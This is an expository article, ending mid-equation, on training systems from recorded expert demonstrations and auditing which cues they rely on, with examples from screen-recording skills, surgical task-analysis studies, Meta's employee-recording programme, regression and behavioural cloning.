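# Learning expert judgement from recorded demonstrations, and auditing what the system has learned

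## What a record of expert work shows and what it leaves out

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for building software that makes skilled decisions by copying people who already make them well. Developers gather records of experts at work, such as a radiologist's readings or a loan officer's approvals, and use them to train a system to reach the same decisions in similar cases. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write the rules down first, but this also means the system has to learn from records that usually contain the case and the decision but seldom the reason for it. The system may therefore come to rely on something that merely accompanied the decision. Auditing such a system means finding out what it relies on and comparing that with what the experts rely on.

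### A task recorded once

Two products brought a simple form of the method to office workers in 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, added a feature called Record and Replay to its Codex app on 18 June (Vaughan, *Record and Replay*, 2026). In July, Anthropic released something similar for its assistant Claude, intended for tasks such as organising invoices in a spreadsheet or preparing a weekly sales report (Sood, *Forget prompts*, 2026).

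Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes how to teach Claude a task by recording it. The user starts a recording on a Mac, does the task as usual for up to about ten minutes, and clicks "Done". Claude receives the screen video, the clicks, the typing and anything the user said. From these it drafts a "skill", which at its simplest is a text file of instructions that Claude can consult whenever the task comes up again. The user reads the draft and saves or dismisses it. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the documentation for the Codex feature, describes much the same process. Codex observes the user's actions and the content of the windows, then drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, the inputs it needs, the steps to follow and how to verify the result.

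Both companies advise users to add information that the recording lacks. Anthropic suggests talking while working because narration supplies context that the screen does not, "like why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". OpenAI asks users to review the draft and add "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions and decision points. *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*, a review in Tom's Guide, is enthusiastic about the feature but still recommends adding the unwritten rules and exceptions by hand.

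Suppose someone records herself filing a restaurant bill and picks "client entertainment" from a menu that also offers "staff meals". The recording shows the receipt, the menu and the click, but not her reason, which may have been a guest's name on the receipt or the amount. If she explains the choice aloud, Claude can write the explanation into the skill. If Claude leaves it out, no record of it remains, because Anthropic keeps screenshots from the session but not the video or audio. A colleague who checks the skill six months later will have only the screenshots, the instructions and whatever the person who made the recording remembers.

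A single recording also captures only one successful path through a task, according to *Before You Create a Claude Skill, Read This* in Artificial Corner, a newsletter for users of these tools. For tasks with many "it depends" moments, the newsletter recommends a conversation with Claude instead, because the back and forth brings out branches that the person did not take in the recording.

Researchers who build such tools treat the same gap as a technical problem. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) describes the difficulty as separating the rules of a workflow from the details of a particular task, and provides 350 recorded desktop demonstrations for work on the problem. Four models given skills drawn from human recordings outperformed the same models without them, by an average of 4.67 to 10.54 points on one set of computer tasks and 3.11 to 7.50 points on another. The gains are modest and measure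 only whether the models completed the tasks. A skill that included the wrong reason could earn the same score, as long as the test tasks resembled the recorded ones.

The design in *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) has a person or another AI agent review the recording before it is reused. The reviewer inspects the steps and screenshots, verifies the task's goal, corrects the descriptions and confirms which text inputs can safely change next time. This should catch obvious misreadings. But a reviewer who did not do the task has to infer the expert's reasons from the screenshots, just as the software does.

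### Terms, with a clerk and her invoices

These tools turn one recording into written instructions. Developers can also train a model on thousands of recorded decisions, but this produces no written instructions for anyone to read through. The terms below help describe what can go wrong, using the example of a clerk who checks invoices before payment.

A *demonstration* is a record of the information in front of an expert during a task and what the expert then did. For example, it might record an invoice as it appeared on a clerk's screen and her click on "pay" or "hold". A *cue* is any piece of information in a case that a person or a system could base a decision on, such as the invoice amount, the supplier's bank details or the file format. A *policy* is the rule, learned or human, that turns a case into a decision. The clerk's policy might be to hold any invoice whose bank details differ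 from those on file, in case someone is impersonating the supplier.

A *spurious cue* correlates with the expert's decisions in the record but is not part of the reason for them. Suppose most of the invoices with changed bank details happened to arrive as scanned paper, while nearly all the others came through an online portal. The clerk holds invoices because their bank details changed and ignores the format, but the format is a spurious cue because scanned invoices are held more often in her records.

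Developers commonly judge a trained system by its *held-out accuracy*, the share of the expert's decisions it predicts correctly in recorded cases excluded from training. Suppose they set aside 1,000 invoices, of which the clerk held 40 and paid 960, and that 38 of the held invoices and 10 of the paid ones were scans. A system that holds every scan and pays everything else would agree with her on 38 holds and 950 payments, a held-out accuracy of 98.8%.

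A *distribution shift* is a difference between a system's training cases and the cases it meets in use. In this example, the shift happens when the firm moves every supplier to the portal. With no scans left, the system pays every invoice. If the mix of invoices is otherwise unchanged, it still agrees with the clerk 96% of the time, which looks like a slight decline, but it pays all 40 of the invoices she would have stopped.

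### Why the expert cannot simply state the rule

The remedy is easy with the clerk because she has one rule and can say what it is. Much professional skill is harder to uncover because it depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, which a person uses in skilled work but cannot fully put into words. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can point to a sign. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell".

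Recording is a plausible way round this when the knowledge consists in doing something a certain way, and builders of the new tools recommend it for this reason. According to *Syll* (2026), which presents an open-source program for automating personal computer tasks, visual cues and wait conditions are often clearer in a recording than in a written prompt. Recording helps less with a judgement, where only the result is visible.

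Trainee surgeons learn largely by watching a senior surgeon and listening to the explanation, so surgical educators have tried to measure how much experts leave out. They compare experts' explanations with the results of cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interview methods in which an analyst takes an expert through a task and asks about the decisions in it.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, presented their results in 2007 and published them the following year. They filmed three colorectal surgeons, each teaching a colonoscopy to a junior resident, and asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An analyst then reviewed the films and interviewed the surgeons, and the team used the interviews to compile checklists of steps and decision points. While they worked, the surgeons had voiced 43%, 25% and 38% of the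 decision points. They had mentioned between 46% and 61% of the 26 steps, but had explained how to carry out only 26% to 50%. All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. (The abstract gives 16 decision points and the methods section 14; the printed list has 16.)

Those surgeons performed a task on camera while narrating it, which is close to what Anthropic now asks of its users. An expense report involves far fewer judgements than a colonoscopy, so the percentages do not carry over. Still, willing and articulate experts left most of their decisions unexplained, and recording a screen would not make that less likely for a hard task.

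Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, separately interviewed ten trauma surgeons about an emergency operation, the insertion of a shunt into the femoral artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments to hand, and one, chosen at random, went through a cognitive task analysis. The four unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps, which is the figure people tend to repeat. The surgeon who went through the analysis gave a fuller and more accurate account than those four, but with only one such surgeon, it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the surgeon.

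A third study, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), examines how surgeons teach cricothyrotomy, a procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three surgeons teaching it and recruited three more to help supply a reference list of its steps. On average, the teachers omitted 73% of the decision steps, but the list contained only five of these, so a single decision changes a surgeon's score by 20 percentage points. The effect of questioning may be the more useful result. In interviews, the surgeons described 44% of all 46 steps unprompted and 66% after the interviewers probed, which still left out a third.

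The unaided accounts behind these three results came from only ten surgeons. The studies are also not very independent, since Clark and Sullivan co-wrote the first two, and the third was filmed at the University of Southern California, where both worked at the time of the colonoscopy study. Such samples cannot establish an omission rate for surgeons, let alone for experts in general. Two other sources nevertheless state the result more broadly. *Identifying the cognitive demands on experts' decision making in liver transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) cites Clark's result as a loss of almost 70% of the information that novices need, which covers more than decision steps. *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, a course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states without qualification that experts omit about 70% of their decisions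 when they describe a complex task. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that, in three procedures, capable surgeons typically left more than half of the decisions out of their own accounts, two of the groups while teaching. It does not show how much an underwriter or a radiologist would omit.

In the two filmed studies, the checklists came from interviews, so every item is something that at least one surgeon managed to say when asked. An omission therefore shows only that an expert left something unsaid, not that the expert could not have said it. Knowledge that no questioning would bring out never reached the lists, so the percentages can understate how much experts leave out. They can also overstate it, because a list compiled from several surgeons may include steps that one of them never takes.

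Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. With years of practice, knowledge that a person once held as facts becomes routine, which runs faster and largely outside awareness, so experts make mistakes as well as omissions when they try to describe it. Forgetting also distorts their accounts. The four Edinburgh transplant surgeons whom Morozova and colleagues interviewed sometimes struggled to recall specific situations, and said they did not remember cases in which their expertise had averted a complication, which an auditor would want to hear about more than almost any others.

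### Two meanings of "knowledge audit"

By the late 1990s, applied psychologists had a method for drawing out some of what experts leave unsaid. Gary Klein's *Knowledge Audit* describes it as an interview technique for determining what distinguishes experts from non-experts in a particular task. It dates the technique to 1998, when Klein, a researcher on how people make decisions in real working conditions, developed it with Laura Militello and Rob Hutton. Morozova and colleagues, who used it as one stage of a longer protocol, cite a 1997 report. The interviewer works through categories of skill that tend to distinguish experts, such as recognising anomalies and improvising. In this established sense, a knowledge audit examines a person's knowledge and need not involve software.

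From here on, *knowledge audit* means any structured check of whether a system relies on the cues experts rely on, and *knowledge-audit interview* means the technique of Klein and his colleagues. The interview can supply the list of experts' cues that an auditor needs before comparing a system with it.

The audit should determine whether the system decides for the same reasons as the expert or only matches the expert's decisions in the recorded cases. Held-out accuracy cannot settle this. In the invoice example, a system that compared bank details would score 100% and one that looked for scans would score 98.8%, and a developer who saw only the second figure would have little reason to worry. Passing the audit also does not mean that the system's decisions are good. If the clerk also held invoices from suppliers with foreign-sounding names, a system that had learned the same habit would pass,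 because the audit compares it with her.

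## Recording expert work and training a system to copy it

An audit depends partly on what the developers chose to record before training started. If they logged the invoice amount and the clerk's click but not the supplier's bank details, no system trained on the log could learn to compare those details, and nobody could tell from the log whether the clerk had compared them.

### Choosing the experts and the cases

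The first decision is whose work to record. IBTimes UK's *Viral Zuckerberg Leaked Audio Adds New Twist to Meta Layoffs* describes a recording of an internal meeting on 30 April 2026 in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, appears to argue that his own engineers produce better training data than outside contractors. He allegedly says that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things". That is reasonable, but smart people are not necessarily good at the task being recorded. In many professions the results of a decision arrive late or never, so colleagues judge who is best mainly by reputation.

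Recording several experts makes the system less likely to copy one person's quirks, but their pooled decisions may not follow any single policy. If one clerk holds invoices with changed bank details and another holds invoices for suspiciously round amounts, a system trained on both will learn a mixture that neither of them uses. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026) makes the more general point that experts can act alike for different reasons and judge similar situations differently. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but it suggests the easy precaution of storing the expert's identity with each decision. It also helps to have several experts judge some of the same cases, to measure how far they disagree, and to give each expert a few cases twice without saying so, to measure how consistent their own judgements are.

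Ordinary work also includes very few of the cases that matter most. The clerk held 4% of her invoices, so a log of 250 would contain about ten holds. Developers can collect extra holds, but they must record how many they added. Otherwise the system will greatly overestimate how common holds are in use. They should also find out who saw the cases first. If a junior colleague pays the easy invoices and passes on the rest, the clerk's record doesn't show what she would do with an easy one.

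### What was on view, and when

A demonstration should contain what the expert could see when she decided, and nothing that arrived later. This is hard to ensure with business databases because they overwrite old values. An invoice that a clerk put on hold in March may have the status "dispute opened" by June because she put it on hold. A system trained on the June version could predict her decisions almost perfectly from the status field, but would be useless on a new invoice, which has no such status yet. Testing on held-out invoices from the same database would not expose the problem, because their status fields would also contain later information.

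Developers can avoid this by saving a copy of the case at the moment of decision, or by keeping a time-stamped history from which they can rebuild it. Time stamps also help an auditor rule out possible reasons for a decision. If the clerk opened the supplier's bank record only after she clicked "hold", that visit cannot have prompted the decision. If she opened it before, it may have prompted the decision, but she may also have found nothing of interest. Dates also matter because, if a firm changes its rules in May, its April and June decisions reflect different policies.

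The opposite error is to omit something the expert knew. A supplier may have phoned that morning, or a colleague may have mentioned a fraud attempt. This information can't be recovered from the database, so the only practical remedy is to ask the expert soon after the decision.

### Recording more than actions

Developers can also record evidence about the expert's reasons. Narration is the easiest kind to collect, but the filmed surgeons didn't mention most of their decisions, and explaining a task can change how a person does it.

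Recording gaze takes less effort from the expert. A group led by Ricardo Bigolin Lanfredi tracked the eyes of five radiologists as they dictated reports on chest X-rays, and in 2022 published more than 3,000 of these sessions in a dataset called REFLACX. When the gaze and speech recordings are aligned in time, a developer can see where a radiologist was looking shortly before naming an abnormality. But looking at something is weak evidence of having used it, because a radiologist also has to look at a rib to decide that it is normal.

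A more direct option is to ask the expert to mark what matters in each case. A developer can use these stated reasons in training, and an auditor can dispute them later. But marking takes time on every case and assumes that the expert knows what matters.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta chose to record the work of many employees rather than collect explanations of it. Its Model Capability Initiative installed software on US employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, which credits Reuters with the original report. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees' keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* quotes an internal memo telling employees that they could help Meta's models improve "simply by doing their daily work".

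Meta's immediate aim was to improve its models' basic computer use. In its announcement, Meta said the models still struggled with tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts (quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026)). The user's reasons hardly matter for learning these tasks, because a menu opens the same way whatever the motive. But Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also described a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Those agents would need judgement, and the recordings were poorly suited to teaching it. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* (2026), citing CNBC, says the tool captured what was on the screen but did not read files or attachments. If a manager read an attached contract and approved it, the recording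 would contain the approval and perhaps a page of the contract, if a snapshot happened to catch it.

Employees objected mostly on other grounds. They asked how Meta would protect health and financial information, given that the tool could observe Gmail. According to Platformer, Bosworth replied that Gmail was an "approved context" and that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. Staff in Europe were outside the programme because of privacy and labour law. Employees also worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. In the week the programme became public, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme. heise online's *After protests* reports that some employees ignored the consent prompt or disabled the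 software through their device settings.

In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to a memo seen by Reuters and reported in The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. This gave employees some privacy, but it would also have biased the record. People pause a recorder when they handle pay, illness or a complaint about a colleague, so the system would have been trained on few of the decisions in which a mistake does the most harm.

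Soon afterwards, on 22 June, Meta halted the programme to investigate how sensitive employee data had become readable by anyone in the company, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). A security alert described in IBTimes UK's *Meta's Creepy Model Capability Program Unmasked* listed 45,000 exposed data tables, including private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth, who had earlier called the data "tightly controlled", admitted that the rollout had fallen short of the company's privacy review. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned.

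It is unclear whether any model learned from the recordings. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, which retells reporting by Business Insider, says a Meta manager stated in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models. In the same month, Bosworth told a staff meeting that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta used the recordings for tests or experimental models, but the company has not explained the apparent conflict. The episode is good evidence of the problems caused by recording people who have not agreed to it, but it does not show how well a system can learn from such recordings.

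### Four ways to learn from the record

The oldest method, *policy capturing*, uses regression on a list of cues. Suppose a loan officer rates 200 applications from 0 to 100. The developer enters each application as a row in a table, with columns for income, existing debt and years in the current job, and a final column for the officer's rating. Regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the ratings, usually by minimising the squared differences. The output is a formula such as

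rating = 30 + 0.8 × income − 1.5 × debt + 2 × years in job,

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has spent five years in the job would get 30 + 32 − 15 + 10 = 57. For yes-or-no decisions, a variant called logistic regression gives a probability instead of a rating.

Such a formula is easy to audit because anyone can read it. But it can only include cues that somebody thought to put in the table, and it may reproduce the officer's judgements without describing the mental process behind them. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called this kind of representation "paramorphic", a term he borrowed from mineralogy, in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960).

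*Behavioural cloning* dispenses with the list of cues. The input is whatever was on view, such as an image of the invoice or a frame from a camera, together with the action the expert took. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers. For each case it assigns a probability to every available action, and training adjusts the numbers to make the expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, training minimises the loss

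L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ),

where N is the number of demonstrations, oᵢ is what was on view in the i-th one, aᵢ is what the expert did, θ stands for the adjustable numbers, and π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Suppose the clerk held an invoice. If the policy gave "hold" a probability of 90%, that invoice adds about 0.11 to the sum before averaging. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 1% it adds 4.6, so training works hardest to remove confident mistakes.

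The formula contains no term for the expert's reasons, so training can lower the loss by using any input that helps predict her action, including the fact that an invoice is a scan. Training produces a policy that can handle images and free text, but the policy consists of thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the expert's goal. Given sequences of situations and actions, and a description of what each action leads to, it searches for a *reward function*, a way of scoring outcomes, that would explain the expert's behaviour. A planning program can then use the reward function to choose actions. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to location data from 25 taxis that had driven over 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They scored each possible route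 by a weighted sum of features such as road type and turns, and assumed that drivers choose a route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Training adjusts the weights until the routes the model predicts have, on average, the same features as the routes the drivers took.

Inferring experts' goals has an advantage over copying their actions when circumstances change. If a bridge closes, a system that has learned what drivers want can plan a new route, whereas a cloned policy has only learned what they did while the bridge was open. The weakness is that many goals fit the same behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, so the developer has to add assumptions to exclude trivial answers. Several sensible answers may also fit. A driver who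 avoids a bridge may dislike the toll or the traffic, and if the bridge always has both, the developer cannot tell which from the record.

The fourth method, *fine-tuning a language model*, takes a model already trained on a very large body of text and continues its training on work traces. A trace may consist of a stated task followed by screen images and the action taken at each step, sometimes with written reasoning in between. The model learns to produce the next piece of the trace, with essentially the same loss as behavioural cloning. Given a new task, it produces actions one at a time, often with an explanation for each.

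For *OpenCUA* (2025), Xinyuan Wang and colleagues recorded people carrying out more than 22,000 computer tasks and turned the recordings into pairs of screens and actions. Their largest model at first publication, with 32 billion parameters, completed 34.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of desktop work, which was a strong result for an openly available model at the time. The training data also included reasoning for each step, which a language model wrote afterwards with access to the recorded action. Training on this reasoning can make a system more capable, because it learns to work through a problem before acting. But an auditor should not mistake the reasoning for the expert's own, since it is a model's guess at why the person took each action.

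### When a copy does better than the expert

Psychologists have known for more than fifty years that a simple copy of an expert does slightly better than the expert in some settings.

In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used judgements from 29 clinicians, some still in training. Each had judged whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, based on each patient's 11 scores on a personality test. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

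Robyn Dawes found the same pattern in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971). He modelled how the admissions committee of the University of Oregon's psychology department rated applicants, using their test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of their previous college. Among students who enrolled, the committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings faculty later gave them, and the model's had a correlation of 0.25. Both correlations are low, partly because the committee had rejected the applicants it thought weakest, so nobody could observe how they would have done.

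The *lens model*, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how a copy can win. It treats the cues as a lens between a judge and the outcome she is trying to predict. One linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues, and another predicts her judgements from the same cues. Her accuracy, the correlation between judgement and outcome, is then

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

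Here Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and Rₛ how well they predict her judgements. G, the matching, is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and it is high when she weights the cues in roughly the way that best predicts the outcome. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors. It is positive when she has some skill that her formula does not capture, such as noticing a useful combination of cues or knowing something not in the table.

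Suppose a loan officer predicts how well borrowers will repay, with Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8, G = 0.9 and C = 0. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. The formula fitted to her ratings is perfectly predictable from the cues, so its Rₛ is 1 and its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The formula is more accurate than the officer, even though it has no information that she lacked.

This is because her ratings combine a steady policy with departures from it. She may be tired in the afternoon, or rate an average applicant harshly after seeing three excellent ones. When C is zero, these departures are unrelated to whether the borrower repays, so they only make her ratings less accurate. Regression across 200 cases averages out the departures and keeps the policy.

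This result depends heavily on setting C to zero. With these numbers, the officer is as accurate as her formula once C reaches about 0.29. If she often telephones employers and learns something useful, some of her apparent inconsistency reflects knowledge that the formula leaves out. The cases she unknowingly rated twice can help separate this knowledge from noise. If her two ratings of the same file differ widely, her departures from the formula are mostly noise. If they agree closely but the formula still predicts them poorly, she is probably using something that the formula lacks.

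Averaging also does not remove consistent bias. Even a perfect weighting of these cues would reach only 0.7, and the gap between 0.63 and 0.7 comes from the officer's mistaken weights, which the formula copies. Suppose she marks down applicants from one part of town, although they repay as reliably as anyone else. Regression will give that address a negative weight, and the formula will apply it to every application from there, even those she would have forgotten to mark down. Correlation can also miss bias. If she rates everybody ten points too low, the correlation does not change, but lenders who approve scores above 60 will turn away good borrowers whether they use her ratings or the formula's.

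A later comparison by Dawes makes it harder to credit these results to the experts' wisdom. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he tested formulas with random weights but sensible directions, so that better grades, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. For Goldberg's patients these formulas averaged 0.30, almost the same as the models of the clinicians. For the Oregon students they averaged 0.39, well above the model of the committee. Equal weights did better still, with 0.34 and 0.48. So a copy can outperform an expert without capturing how the expert weighs the evidence, perhaps just by using roughly the right cues consistently.

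Where reliable outcomes exist, learning from them may work better than copying anyone's judgement. When Dawes fitted a formula directly to the psychiatric diagnoses and tested it on other patients, it reached 0.46. Copying an expert makes most sense when outcomes are slow, rare or disputed, but that is also when it is hardest to tell whether the expert was right.

In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 35 descriptors, such as the month and the condition of the leaves. They built one set from what an expert told them, and a program called AQ11 derived the other from 290 diagnosed cases. On 340 further cases, the learned rules ranked the correct disease first 97.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the expert's stated rules.

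This is the most striking early result in favour of learning from cases, and it fits what the surgical studies later found about explanations. The expert could evidently recognise the diseases better than the stated rules could. But the learned rules also drew on expert knowledge, because people who knew the crop had chosen the 35 descriptors and so had already excluded most of what might have misled the program. The test cases also came from the same collection as the training cases, so they could not expose a rule that relied on a quirk of that collection.

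### Teachers who mark what matters

If the developer's choice of cues matters so much, experts could make that choice themselves while they demonstrate. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) built a method for this in *CIVIL* and tested it on a robot arm. In their example, a person teaches the arm to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The arm may learn to reach for a spot beside the bowl rather than for the cup, and more demonstrations with the same arrangement will not correct it.

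In CIVIL, the teacher attaches small printed markers to the objects that matter, then steers the arm through the task while giving spoken instructions such as "pick up the cup". A camera tracks the markers. Software finds the objects the teacher mentioned or marked and blacks out the rest of each image. Training has two phases. In the first, one network condenses the masked images into a short list of features, some of which must match the marker positions, and a second network learns to predict the teacher's actions from them. The action loss is the behavioural cloning loss, computed on masked images instead of full ones. In the second phase, another network learns to produce the same features from unmasked images, so that the arm can later work without markers or speech. The software also paints the markers out of the training images so that the arm doesn't learn to depend on them.

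Several of the tasks included a spurious cue. In one, the arm had to stir the pan if it held vegetables and scoop if it held meat. During training, a tomato always stood nearby when the pan held vegetables, and a sauce bottle when it held meat, so the arm could have chosen correctly without looking in the pan. During testing, these objects no longer reliably indicated what the pan held. Across four such tasks, each taught with 10 or 20 demonstrations, the arm succeeded more often with CIVIL than with either of two rival methods.

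Ten students then taught the arm to place a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes they gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 when they also used markers and speech. Dai and colleagues pooled the demonstrations and trained each system on a sample representing seven minutes of teaching. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests after learning from 13 demonstrations, while ordinary behavioural cloning succeeded in about 40% after learning from 15.

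The difference is large, but the study is small. Each system faced nine arrangements in each of three training runs, for a total of 27 trials. Eight of the ten students had used robots before. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from ignoring the wrong objects. The cup started in the same place every time, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of the tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL. The clutter on the table may have caused these failures, or 15 demonstrations may have been too few to learn the movement.

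A similar doubt applies to the most dramatic simulated result. The arm learned to lift a block from the left and right of a table, then had to lift one from the centre. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the rival methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of randomly placed blocks, labelled with the blocks' positions but not with actions. If some of those blocks were near the centre, the images had already helped the arm learn to locate blocks there.

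The paper attributes part of the benefit to needing fewer demonstrations when there are fewer features. For the linear policy that it analyses, the total squared error in the weights is proportional to the number of features divided by the number of demonstrations, so ten times as many features require about ten times as many demonstrations. This is a good reason to discard irrelevant features early, but it does not support the paper's claim that the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

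The method assumes that teachers know which features they act on. This is plausible for someone moving a cup but much less so for a radiologist or a loan officer, since people often have poor insight into how they weigh evidence. Dai and colleagues themselves say that language may not convey subconscious visual cues. Omissions are especially damaging in CIVIL because the software blacks out whatever the teacher fails to mark or mention. The second phase does not restore what was blacked out, since the last network learns to imitate features that came from the masked images. A surgeon who taught this way and left out as much as the colonoscopy teachers did could hide from the system the signs she relied on.

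## How a system comes to rely on the wrong cue

A system that learns from whatever predicts the expert's action can go badly wrong. In an invented example, a hospital trains a system on the judgements of an experienced triage nurse, who marked 200 of 1,000 recorded patients urgent. The field "blood culture ordered" is ticked for 190 of the urgent patients and 10 of the other 800. A blood culture is a test for bacteria in the blood, and doctors ordered most of these tests because the nurse suspected a serious infection.

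A rule that uses only this field, and marks a patient as urgent if the field is ticked, matches the nurse's judgement on 190 urgent patients and 790 others, or 98% of the record. The hospital then installs the rule at the front desk, where patients arrive before anyone has ordered a test. The field is now blank for everybody, so the rule identifies none of the urgent patients. It still matches the nurse's judgement 80% of the time, because 80% of her patients are not urgent.

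A misleading cue can get into a record in at least five ways. It may be an effect of the decision, like the blood culture, or a trace of the expert's previous action. It may correlate with something the expert saw but nobody recorded. It may coincide with the decision because of the place, time or equipment of the recording. Or the expert may have used it, although she should not have.

### Effects of the decision

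Both the blood culture and the "dispute opened" status on the clerk's invoices appear in the record because of the expert's decision. Saving each case as it stood when the expert decided removes most cues of this kind.

A copy of the case saved when the expert enters a judgement can still contain traces of that judgement, because people often act on a judgement before they enter it. A nurse may order a blood culture at ten past nine and click "urgent" at a quarter past. The saved copy would already contain the order, and the time stamps would make it look as if the test came before the judgement, because the database doesn't record when she began to suspect an infection. A developer can find more of these traces by checking, for each field, who fills it in and what prompts them to do so.

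### Copying the previous action

Experts' decisions tend to resemble their previous ones. A nurse who rates the same patient every hour seldom changes her rating, so "same as last hour" predicts her ratings very well without using any medical knowledge. That rule fails in the hour when the patient gets worse, which is when the rating matters.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a version of this in simulated city driving. Their demonstrations came from a driving program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The cloned system received a camera image, the car's own speed and a direction such as "take the next right". In the demonstrations, a car stopped at a red light nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame, so low speed predicted no acceleration. The cloned system stopped too often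 and then had difficulty moving off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

The system had no direct access to its previous action here, but the car's speed indicated what that action had been. Deleting the previous action from the inputs is therefore not enough if something else reveals it. Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the same network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to detect visual evidence such as traffic lights and free road. In an unfamiliar town with new weather and no traffic, this raised the share of completed trips from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic, the share rose from 13% to 24%, and some cars still got stuck.

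Wen and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how they trained a network to summarise the situation while a second, opposing network helped to remove all information about the previous action. Removing all of it can go too far, because the previous action is sometimes part of the expert's reason for the next one. For example, a driver who has begun to brake has some reason to keep braking, since switching back and forth would be worse than sticking to either choice.

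In the driving experiments, two models trained on the same ten hours of driving with the same settings, differing only in the random numbers used in training, failed in different ways. One tended to hit other vehicles, and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. The recorded demonstrations do not determine which cues a system will use, so an audit covers only the trained model that the auditor examined. If the developer retrains it, even on the same data, the auditor has to check again.

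### What the expert saw and the record lacks

Suppose the nurse notices that some patients have grey, clammy skin, which nobody enters in the record. Porters notice it too, and bring those patients in by wheelchair. The nurse pays no attention to the wheelchair, but it appears in the record and predicts her decision, so a system will learn to use it. Skin colour is a *confounder* because it influences both the cue and the nurse's decision, which makes them correlated. Saving the case as it stood when she decided would not remove the cue, because the patient had already arrived by wheelchair. The cue stops predicting her decision when the hospital starts bringing everyone in by wheelchair.

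Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim studied the general problem in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2020). According to Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, this line of work identifies patterns of cause and effect among the variables that still allow a system to match the expert exactly. Sometimes the developer can compare cases that agree on certain recorded variables, and within those groups the hidden influence no longer links the cue to the decision.

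Shao and colleagues look at cases where an exact match is impossible, and separate confounders that the expert sees from those that the expert doesn't see either. In their example, experts at an airline set profit margins with seasonal demand and outside events in mind, neither of which is in the data. The final ticket price also moves with operating costs, which the experts do not know when they set the margin. In symbols, the recorded action at time t is

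aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ,

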